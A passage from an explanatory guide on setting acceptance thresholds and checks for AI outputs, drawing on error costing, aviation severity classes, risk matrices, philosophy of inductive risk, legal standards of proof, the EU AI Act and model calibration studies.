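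The main flaw in the estimate is that it prices what the provider pays and leaves out most of what the patient loses. This follows from how Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error, which is what the organisation that deploys the model would pay to avoid one. A patient who loses a year of health to a wrong diagnosis and never sues adds nothing to the price. If one wrong diagnosis in 100 cost the patient $100,000 in health and earnings, the average loss to patients would be $1,000 per error, three times the malpractice figure. (The two figures shouldn't be added together, because a payout moves part of the patient's loss to the provider.)

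The method also makes an error look cheaper when errors are more common. If 1 diagnosis in 20 were wrong and the number of suits stayed the same, the estimated cost per error would fall to about $67, because the same payouts would be spread over five times as many errors.

Even as a measure of the provider's costs, $333 is rough. It may be too high, because some of the claims may concern surgery or treatment rather than diagnosis, and some may end without a payout. But it also leaves out damage to the provider's reputation and staff time spent on disputes. It is best used as a low estimate of the total harm, and a hospital should add patients' losses before deciding what to check.

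### When a few errors cause most of the loss

An average estimated from past errors can be badly wrong when losses are very unequal. If 99.9% of errors cost $10 and 0.1% cost $1 million, the mean cost is about $1,010. A designer who looks at 100 past errors has about a 90% chance of finding none of the million-dollar ones, and she would then estimate the average at $10. If she finds one, her estimate is about $10,000, so no sample of that size can give her an estimate close to $1,010.

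To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the million-dollar errors, she would need to examine about 3,000 errors. If the model gets 4% of its answers wrong, that means grading about 75,000 answers. It is usually more practical to identify which wrong outputs could cause large losses and estimate how often the model produces them. She can test the model on situations where those outputs might occur.

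This approach can also lead to a check that takes less work. A rule that stopped only the million-dollar errors, such as a limit on payment size, would remove about $1,000 of the $1,010 average loss while catching just one error in a thousand.

The average loss may still understate the problem for a small organisation. A company with $500,000 in the bank could afford $100,000 of small errors but would not survive a single large one. It may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk, for the same reason people buy insurance.

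### When one fault affects many people

Different people usually make different mistakes, but a language model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, so small losses add up to a large one.

Suppose a million people ask a model about a rule, and each wrong answer costs $10. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 will be wrong and the total loss will be very close to $100,000. If instead there is a 1% chance that the model has learned the rule wrongly and misleads everybody, the loss will be either nothing or $10 million. The average loss is $100,000 in both cases, but a $10 million loss is much harder to recover from. The cost per error may also rise with the number of errors, as when a help desk that can correct 50 bad bookings a day is faced with 10,000.

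Aviation engineers look for this kind of problem because their calculations often assume that failures are independent. The FAA warns that failures that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or even catastrophic in combination. It recommends separately analyzing shared causes, such as a specification or maintenance mistake, that could make several parts fail together.

The loss from a repeated fault also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If a model gives 10,000 answers a day, a fault makes 2% of them wrong, and each wrong answer costs $10, the loss is $2,000 a day, or $180,000 over 90 days. Checking every answer at $1 each would cost $10,000 a day, five times the loss. But a reviewer who reads 50 random answers a day, and recognises the fault when she sees it, has an 87% chance of finding it within two days, at a total cost of $100. Checking a small sample can therefore be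 worthwhile even when checking every answer is not.

The FAA's guidance on hidden failures uses similar arithmetic. One way to comply is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time a failure can stay hidden at or below 1/1,000. For a part that fails once in 100,000 hours, that means finding any failure within 100 hours.

### Using a range of losses

All these estimates are uncertain, so a designer should see whether her decision changes across the range of plausible losses. Zellinger and Thomson recommend this too, and note that the best model is often the same over a wide range of prices. The 30-second check described earlier breaks even at a loss of $31.25. If an error costs between $50 and $5,000, the check is worth using, and the designer doesn't need a better estimate.

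The specialist's second opinion breaks even when an error costs $637.50, so an estimated range of $100 to $5,000 doesn't show whether it is worth buying. If an error costs $100, the second opinion wastes $17.20 per diagnosis. If an error costs $5,000, skipping it wastes $139.60 per diagnosis. A single mid-range guess would hide this difference. The designer should pay for the second opinion unless she thinks the low figure is more than about eight times as likely as the high one.

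### Severity classes

Organisations that can't agree on a price for a death, or don't want to set one, can instead sort failures by severity and decide how often each class may occur. The FAA does this for system failures on large aircraft.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
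| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Failures with no effect on safety have no limit, and manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet the limit for minor ones. The limits apply to each kind of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

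The figure of 1 in 1 billion dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They decided that accidents caused by system faults should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

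The figure therefore rests on an accident rate from the 1960s and two round numbers. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it doesn't accept the number alone as proof. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below 1 in 1 billion is not enough. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

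Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by watching for failures, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA also acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. It relies partly on carefully controlling how engineers specify, design and verify them, and applies more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

Designers of AI systems can use the same method with their own numbers. Suppose a model makes a tenfold dosing error in 1 answer in 1,000, and a hospital will allow such an error to reach a nurse in only 1 answer in 100,000. The checks on the model's answers then have to catch 99% of those errors. Two checks that each catch 90% would be enough if they missed errors independently. If they both missed the same errors, ten times as many would reach a nurse as the hospital allows.

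### Influence and consequence

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a way to assess the risk of using AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The risk depends on *model influence*, the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence*, the seriousness of the harm if the decision is wrong. The higher the risk, the stricter the standards the model should meet and the more the company should tell the FDA about the model.

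One of its two hypothetical examples involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. The model alone would determine this, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone without treatment during the reaction, so the consequence is also high. The overall risk is therefore high.

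In the other example, a model inspects images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence rating is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. The consequence rating stays high because a badly filled vial is just as harmful however it was inspected.

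How much protection the sample gives depends on how many vials the fault affects. If the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a batch of 10,000, it has a 0.2% chance of catching the fault when only one vial is underfilled, and about a 99% chance when a fifth of them are. A rating of "low influence" is therefore much easier to justify for repeated faults than for isolated ones.

The FDA still lists the scheme as a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page, and the scheme's recommendations are not binding. In January, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released a separate document with ten joint principles for using AI in drug development.

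### What can go wrong with a risk matrix

The FDA's scheme is a *risk matrix*, a table that turns two ratings into an overall level of risk. Most risk matrices combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that they can rank risks wrongly and often give different risks the same rating. A typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Cox also argued that the categories can't show where to spend money on reducing risk, and that two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

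A small example shows how the ranking goes wrong. Suppose a matrix divides probability at 50% and loss at $500. Hazards below both thresholds are low, those above both are high, and the rest are medium.

| Hazard | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of losing $150 | Medium | $90 |
| 40% chance of losing $350 | Low | $140 |
| 15% chance of losing $600 | Medium | $90 |

A risk matrix can give its lowest rating to the hazard with the largest expected loss. Cox found that these matrices can do worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI errors may well follow that pattern, with many small mistakes and a few disasters.

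Severity is also hard to rate when the same error can have very different results. For example, no single severity rating fits an error that costs $10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $1 million in the other.

Cox did find some value in risk matrices. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, sets out three conditions for a matrix coloured green, yellow and red. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity must not move a risk straight from green to red. Equal risks must have the same colour as far as a grid allows, at least at the extremes.

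Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The lowest row and column are green, the cell where both ratings are highest is red, and the rest are yellow. Such a matrix reliably separates the largest risks from the smallest, but it can rank the ones in between wrongly. If the scales run to 100% and $900 and are divided into equal thirds, a 30% chance of losing $850 is green and a 35% chance of losing $350 is yellow. Yet the expected loss is $255 for the green risk and $122.50 for the yellow one.

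The green bottom row is a particular problem for AI because, if the lowest probability band runs from zero to a third, a 2% chance of a fatal overdose is rated green. A matrix for such errors needs much narrower bands at the bottom, like those used in aviation, where each limit is a hundredth of the one before.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a weather warning system that addresses some of the other problems. Every category has a numerical definition, so two forecasters with the same probabilities will reach the same rating. The severity categories also overlap. In the paper's rainfall example, "moderate or worse" means more than 100 mm in a day, "severe or worse" more than 150 mm, and "extreme" more than 200 mm. The forecaster rates the probability of each, and the highest resulting warning applies.

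The overlap matters because separate categories can hide a risk by splitting it up. Suppose a warning requires a probability of at least 10%. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would not trigger a warning, but an 11% chance of moderate rain alone would trigger one. With overlapping categories, the first forecast has a 27% chance of "moderate or worse" rain, so it triggers a warning.

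Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score the ratings against what later happens. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Taggart and Wilke tried the method on simulated forecasts and on rainfall from a single cyclone, not on AI errors. A hospital could adapt it to dosing errors, with categories such as "needs extra monitoring or worse", "lasting harm or worse" and "death". The hospital would soon learn whether its ratings for the mildest category were accurate, but deaths would probably be too rare to test its ratings for the worst one.

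## Why the seriousness of a mistake may set how sure one must be

Whether a dose is right depends on the child's weight and the strength of the drug, not on how much harm a wrong dose would do, so it can seem odd to demand more certainty about a dose than about a film. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether the harm from a mistake should affect how much evidence people need before they accept a claim.

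### The argument from inductive risk

*Inductive risk* is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel in 1965, but the best-known version of the argument from inductive risk is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on an ethical judgement about how bad a mistake would be.

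Rudner compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug. If tests made each claim 99% likely, a manufacturer could reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

The possible harm affects only how much doubt is tolerable, not how likely either claim is to be true. Douglas stresses that wanting something to be true is still no reason to believe it.

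Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He asked why they didn't demand a higher probability, and whether they had consciously considered how sure they needed to be. He thought scientists who ignore such judgements still make them, but haphazardly.

### Could the expert just report a probability?

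Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgement, and concludes that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He thinks they should work out how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor might want to give it to children, and a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would be too strict for the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

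Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counts the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admits that his proposal doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

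Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists have to make judgements about error long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists have classified the same slides of the rats' liver tissue at least three times, with different results. They did so for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree and settled the classifications by majority vote.

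A pathologist examining liver slides from rats given dioxin who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and can lead to weak regulation. Calling every borderline growth cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous and can burden industry unnecessarily. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally reduce bias, but here the two higher doses also caused liver damage visible on the slides, which could reveal which rats had received them. After the 1990 count of growths, Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

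The people who measure an AI system's error rate face the same problem. Suppose they grade 1,000 doses and find 20 clearly wrong and another 20 debatable, perhaps because of how the model rounded them. The error rate is 2% or 4%, depending on whether they count the debatable doses as errors. For the 30-second check described earlier, the break-even loss is about $58 at 2% and $31.25 at 4%. If an error costs $45, the check is worth using at 4% but not at 2%, so the graders have in effect made that decision for the hospital. They could instead report both rates and let the hospital choose, as Jeffrey would presumably advise, but only if they notice that they are making a choice.

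Small samples require another judgement, about whether finding no harm is good enough evidence of safety. The dioxin study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer. The lowest dose produced no detectable increase, and scientists disagreed about whether that meant it was safe. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. A hospital that tests a model on 50 doses and finds no errors has to make a similar judgement, because it would have about a 60% chance of that result even if the true error rate were 1%.

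Philosophers still disagree about how far the argument goes. Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that recent criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. Douglas herself accepts that ethical judgements are unnecessary when a mistake is extremely unlikely or would affect nothing outside the research.

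### Systems that have to act

Jeffrey's proposal suits a chatbot better than a payment system, which has to either send the money or hold it. A chatbot with well-calibrated confidence can tell a nurse that a dose is 98% likely to be right and let her decide what to do.

Jeffrey discusses a similar case. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break can express that belief precisely by betting at odds of 4 to 1, but if he goes skating, he can't arrange to fall in only part way. If an afternoon's skating is worth 1 to him and a soaking is worth −1, weighting each outcome by its relative likelihood gives 4 − 1 = 3, so he should skate. If a soaking would be ten times as bad, the sum is 4 − 10 = −6, so he should stay off the ice, although his opinion of the ice hasn't changed.

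Part of Jeffrey's proposal still works for a system that acts. One component can estimate the probability that a payment is correct, while a separate rule, set by people, determines how high that probability must be before the money is sent. A designer who keeps the software's default threshold is also choosing one. If the system sends every payment that is more than 95% likely to be correct and holds the rest, it treats sending a wrong payment as 19 times as bad as holding a correct one, even if nobody intended that.

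The problem also arises for systems that only give advice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. An AI system that can only show a green or an amber light beside an answer has to turn its probability into one or the other, and the right cut-off depends on what the user will do with the answer.

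Jeffrey's point about the doctor and the vet also applies to companies that sell one model for many uses. A single threshold for every customer would be too low for some and too high for others. The company could instead supply the probability that an output is correct and let each customer set a threshold, provided the customer knows how serious a mistake would be.

### The standard of proof

A criminal court can't just report a probability either. It has to convict or acquit, and either could be a mistake. The legal scholar John Kaplan argued in 1968 that the costs of the two mistakes should determine how sure a jury has to be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out his formula. If P is the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one, the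 jury should convict when:

P·Dg > (1 − P)·Di

The left side is the expected harm of acquitting and the right side is the expected harm of convicting. Solving for P gives:

P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, Dg/Di is 1/9 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 90%. With an 85% chance of guilt, convicting has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and acquitting has an expected harm of 0.85, so the jury should acquit. At 95%, the expected harms are 0.45 and 0.95, so the jury should convict.

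When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. This fits the usual standard in civil cases, where the claimant has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The lecture notes add that civil cases are different because the court can't undo a loss that has already happened. If it refuses to award damages, the injured person bears all of it. Holding back an AI answer is similar, because the person waiting for it bears the consequences of the delay.

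The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, not on their size. Convicting an innocent person is much worse when the charge is murder than when it is petty theft, but so is letting a guilty person go. If both harms were a hundred times as great, the threshold would still be 90%. For the same reason, a medical emergency doesn't automatically call for more certainty than a routine appointment, since it can increase the harm of waiting as much as the harm of a mistake.

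The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the numbers of false convictions and false acquittals depend on how strong the cases are. A 90% threshold therefore doesn't mean that one conviction in ten is wrong, or that courts will make nine false acquittals for every false conviction. Suppose 900 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and 100 are each 50% likely to be. With a 90% threshold, the courts convict the 900, of whom about 45 are innocent, and acquit the 100, of whom about 50 are guilty. Likewise, a designer can't tell from the acceptance threshold alone how many released answers will be wrong.

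Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, objects to putting a number on reasonable doubt. He suggests there may be something immoral about convicting people while telling oneself that one in 20 could be innocent. He distinguishes a system that convicts perhaps one innocent person in a hundred, although every jury tries to avoid mistakes, from one that tells juries to aim for that rate. He fears that openly accepting a measured risk would make people more callous about false convictions and less secure against them.

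Software that compares a probability with a threshold needs a number, whereas a jury can follow a standard stated only in words. Not publishing the number therefore only hides it from the people it affects. Tribe himself says that if courts did punish people despite measured doubt, being candid about it could create pressure for reform. That is a good reason for designers to publish their thresholds.

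### Objections to letting costs decide

Adding up expected losses can let tiny benefits to many people outweigh a terrible harm to a few. Suppose a check adds six seconds for each of ten million users. If their time is worth $1 a minute, the check costs $0.10 per user, or $1 million in total. If it would prevent two serious injuries, and the designer puts the cost of each at $400,000, it saves only $800,000. On this calculation the designer should drop the check, even though keeping it would cost each user only ten cents and spare two people serious injury.

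The usual defence is that each user might make the same choice for herself. Her chance of injury is one in five million, which at $400,000 per injury comes to 8 cents, and she saves 10 cents' worth of time. People accept small risks for small conveniences whenever they drive to a shop. This defence is reasonable if the users who save time also run the risk, but it fails if the people injured are pedestrians who never agreed to it. Putting a higher price on injuries doesn't fully answer the objection. A price of $1 million would justify the six-second check, but a 15-second check would cost $2.5 million and still fail the test.

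The organisation that sets the threshold is often not the one that suffers from mistakes. With the clinic's appointment letters, most of the loss from a wrong date fell on the patient. A clinic that counted only its own $42.50 would reject a check with a break-even loss of $100, even though the check is worthwhile when patients' losses count too. Jeffrey's proposal doesn't solve this, because the doctor who decides whether to use the vaccine isn't the child who receives it. Making the clinic pay for patients' losses would help, as would giving patients a say in the threshold.

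Individual employees may have the opposite incentive. A wrong answer harms someone and leaves a record of who approved it, but when a correct answer is held back for an hour, often nobody can tell what the delay cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs $500, holding back a correct one costs $10, and the only choice is to release an answer or hold it. A reviewer who counts both costs fully should release answers that are more than about 98% likely to be right. If she hears about every mistake but only a tenth of the delays, holding back a correct answer seems to cost $1, and her threshold rises to 99.8%. She will then hold back an answer that is 99% likely to be right, at an expected cost of $9.90, to avoid an expected loss of $5.

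The same organisation can therefore check too little because it ignores its customers' losses and too much because its staff fear blame. To correct the excessive checking, it needs to record what happens to the answers it holds back, including how many turn out to be correct and how long people waited for them.

A designer can also bias an estimate without meaning to. The earlier malpractice calculation gave two figures for the cost of a wrong diagnosis, and only the higher one justified a specialist's second opinion. A hospital manager who already wants to avoid paying for second opinions may find the lower figure more convincing. Tribe warns that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to measure, and seconds saved are easier to measure than a patient's fear or loss of trust.

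Refusing to estimate the cost doesn't remove the bias, because the manager still has to decide whether to buy the second opinion. It is better for someone to estimate the loss before anyone calculates the break-even point, and for someone who gains nothing from the decision to review the estimate. Publishing the whole range of estimates also helps others see when a decision depends on a conveniently chosen figure.

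### Minimising expected loss or setting a ceiling

One way to keep many small savings from outweighing serious harm to people is to set a fixed limit on the risk of that harm. When Douglas was writing, US regulators accepted a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000,000 from chemicals that damage DNA. Aviation's severity classes work similarly.

A ceiling can lead to a different choice from minimising expected loss. In the made-up figures below, a severe dosing error costs $100,000.

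| Option | Severe errors per 100,000 answers | Expected loss from errors, per answer | Cost of checking and delay, per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Automatic check | 2 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Pharmacist's check | 0.5 | $0.50 | $4.00 | $4.50 |

The automatic check has the lowest total cost. But if the hospital allows at most 1 severe error per 100,000 answers, only the pharmacist's check is acceptable. It costs an extra $300,000 per 100,000 answers and prevents 1.5 more severe errors, so the hospital pays $200,000 for each additional severe error it prevents. A limit on errors still puts a price on harm, without stating it. If the pharmacist's check cost $40 per answer instead of $4, the hospital would pay $2.6 million per error prevented, and that money might save more patients in another ward.

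A ceiling that covers only errors can also do harm when waiting is dangerous. If the pharmacist's check delayed urgent treatment, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. The ceiling should therefore cover severe harm from delays as well as from wrong answers. Designers also need to consider how many people are affected. A cancer risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is small for each person, but across a country of 300 million it still means 300 cancers.

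For many high-stakes uses, a sensible compromise is to rule out any option that exceeds the ceiling and choose the cheapest of the rest. If every option exceeds it, the designer should compare the system with what people would use instead before abandoning it.

A still more cautious rule is *minimax*, which means choosing the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Suppose nobody knows whether a new model gets 4% or 0.1% of $500 payments wrong. Without a check, the expected loss per payment is $20 at the higher error rate and $0.50 at the lower. With the 30-second check, the total cost is $5 at the higher rate and about $0.95 at the lower. Someone following minimax would choose the check because its worst case is $5 instead of $20. Someone minimising expected loss would choose it only if there were more than about a 3% chance that the model has the higher error rate.

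Jeffrey considers minimax too cautious as a general rule, because it amounts to assuming that nature is out to get you. He still thinks it is right in some circumstances, but says nobody has explained which ones. The first weeks of a new system seem a reasonable candidate, because the designer has little evidence about its error rate. She can relax the rule once she has graded enough outputs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

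The European Union's AI Act (2024) also makes the standard depend on the consequences. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and prioritising emergency calls. A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

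Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, so the Act leaves part of the choice of threshold to the company that profits from the system.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The article doesn't generally require anyone to check each output before release, so a high-risk system can still give fast answers.

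The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

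## Deciding answer by answer which outputs to check

An acceptance threshold is useful only if the system can estimate how likely each answer is to be right. A hospital that releases doses that are more than 99.6% likely to be right and sends the rest to a pharmacist needs an estimate for every dose, and producing that estimate has to take much less work than asking the pharmacist.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

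The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this probability is also generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people who express that much confidence are right.

A designer can also run the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If four runs out of five give 0.4 ml and one gives 4 ml, the 4 ml answer looks suspicious. This takes five times as much computing, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes on every run.

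A second model can also score the answer. Kiyani and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat rate GPT-4o-mini's solutions to MATH problems from 0 to 1. On easy problems, correct solutions averaged 0.90 and wrong ones 0.33. On the hardest problems, where mistakes were most common, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, so the scores separated right from wrong less clearly. The two models may also make some of the same mistakes.

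### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated score that is the same for every answer doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Suppose an error-free check costs $2 and a wrong payment costs $500, so the acceptance threshold is 99.6%. The model gets 40 payments in a thousand wrong.

If all thousand payments score 96%, they fall below the threshold and the system checks them all, for $2,000. Suppose instead that a different score puts 900 payments at about 99.9%, with 1 of them wrong, and 100 at 61%, with 39 of them wrong. The system releases the 900, loses $500 on the one mistake, and spends $200 checking the other 100, for a total of $700. Both scores are calibrated, but the second saves $1,300 because it better separates likely mistakes from the rest.

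Kiyani and colleagues prove a general version of this. There is little risk in accepting an answer with a score near 1 or rejecting one with a score near 0. When most scores are near the middle, the system has to run the check most of the time.

### How well current models know when they are wrong

Results for recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

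They used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random among the four options and always saying "25%". One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

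However, the Brier score measures more than calibration. A model that was right 60% of the time and gave every answer 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.24, which is worse than the random guesser. A bad score can come from false confidence or just from probabilities near 50%. Flash-Lite's bad score came mostly from false confidence on the spatial puzzles and the book quotations.

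*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) looked at newer models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always reported high confidence. On questions with buried evidence, it gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90% or more and only 5 with less. Those 118 answers averaged 98.4% confidence, but only 81.4% were right. A 90% threshold would have released 22 wrong answers and held back 4. Confidence varied more for Anthropic's Fable 5, which was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

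Some scores have the opposite fault. The numbers are badly off, but their order is useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, put a probability on each, and then try them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and solved 9, or 10.3%. But it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70. The model was forecasting success rather than rating its confidence in a finished answer, and nine successes are a small sample, especially as several were closely related.

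A designer can correct numbers like these by grading a sample of past outputs and replacing each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 3 of the 8 conjectures that it rated between 80% and 89%, so "85%" would become about 38%. The same correction would turn GPT-5.6 Sol's "98%" into about 82%, but nearly every answer would still have the same score. The correction may also stop working when the questions change. A hospital that fitted it on adult doses would need to grade some children's doses before using it for children.

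### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Kiyani and colleagues designed *Selective Strong Verification* for systems that have an easy-to-compute score for every answer and a resource-intensive check that should be used sparingly. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one, and runs the resource-intensive check on everything in between. This resembles the rule for releasing, checking or discarding an answer, but it doesn't require trustworthy probabilities. The designer chooses what share of wrong answers the system may accept and what share of correct answers it may reject, and the system adjusts the thresholds until it meets both targets.

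The system also runs the costly check on a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject without it. The method depends on these *random audits*, as the rule for moving the upper threshold shows.

The upper threshold moves only when the costly check finds a wrong answer. Suppose the target is to accept 10% of wrong answers, the system audits one in ten of the answers above the threshold, and the step size is 0.01. A wrong answer from the middle band lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, because the system had already chosen to check it. A wrong answer found by an audit raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09. The factor of ten accounts for the roughly nine other wrong answers that get through for each one the audits find.

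Take 100 wrong answers, with 10 above the upper threshold and 90 in the middle band. The audits find about 1 of the 10, which raises the threshold by 0.09, and the 90 lower it by 0.09 in total. The threshold stays put, and the system is accepting close to 10% of wrong answers, as intended. (The lower threshold works the same way, using correct answers that the system would have rejected.)

Without audits, the system would never detect a wrong answer above the upper threshold. It would detect mistakes only in the middle band, and each of those lowers the threshold, so it would accept more and more answers unchecked while its records showed no accepted errors. If the model gave, with high confidence, wrong doses for a newly approved drug, they would all pass, and the hospital would find out only when somebody was harmed or happened to notice.

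Kiyani and colleagues prove that the method's error rates stay within their targets, plus a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates, for any stream of questions and any quality of quick score. With one in ten answers audited and a step size of 0.05, their formula gives a margin of about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and about 3 points after 100,000, at 95% confidence. A 10% target therefore guarantees very little in the first months of a typical product. The method did much better than its guarantee in the experiments, where the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4% with both targets at 5%.

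The 10% target is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The number of mistakes that get through therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. In every thousand answers, 4 mistakes get through if the model gets 4% wrong, and 40 if it gets 40% wrong.

### What the method saved

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in four-by-four Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and the resource-intensive check compared the move with the known solution.

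| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No costly checks | 33.6% | 0 |
| Selective, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

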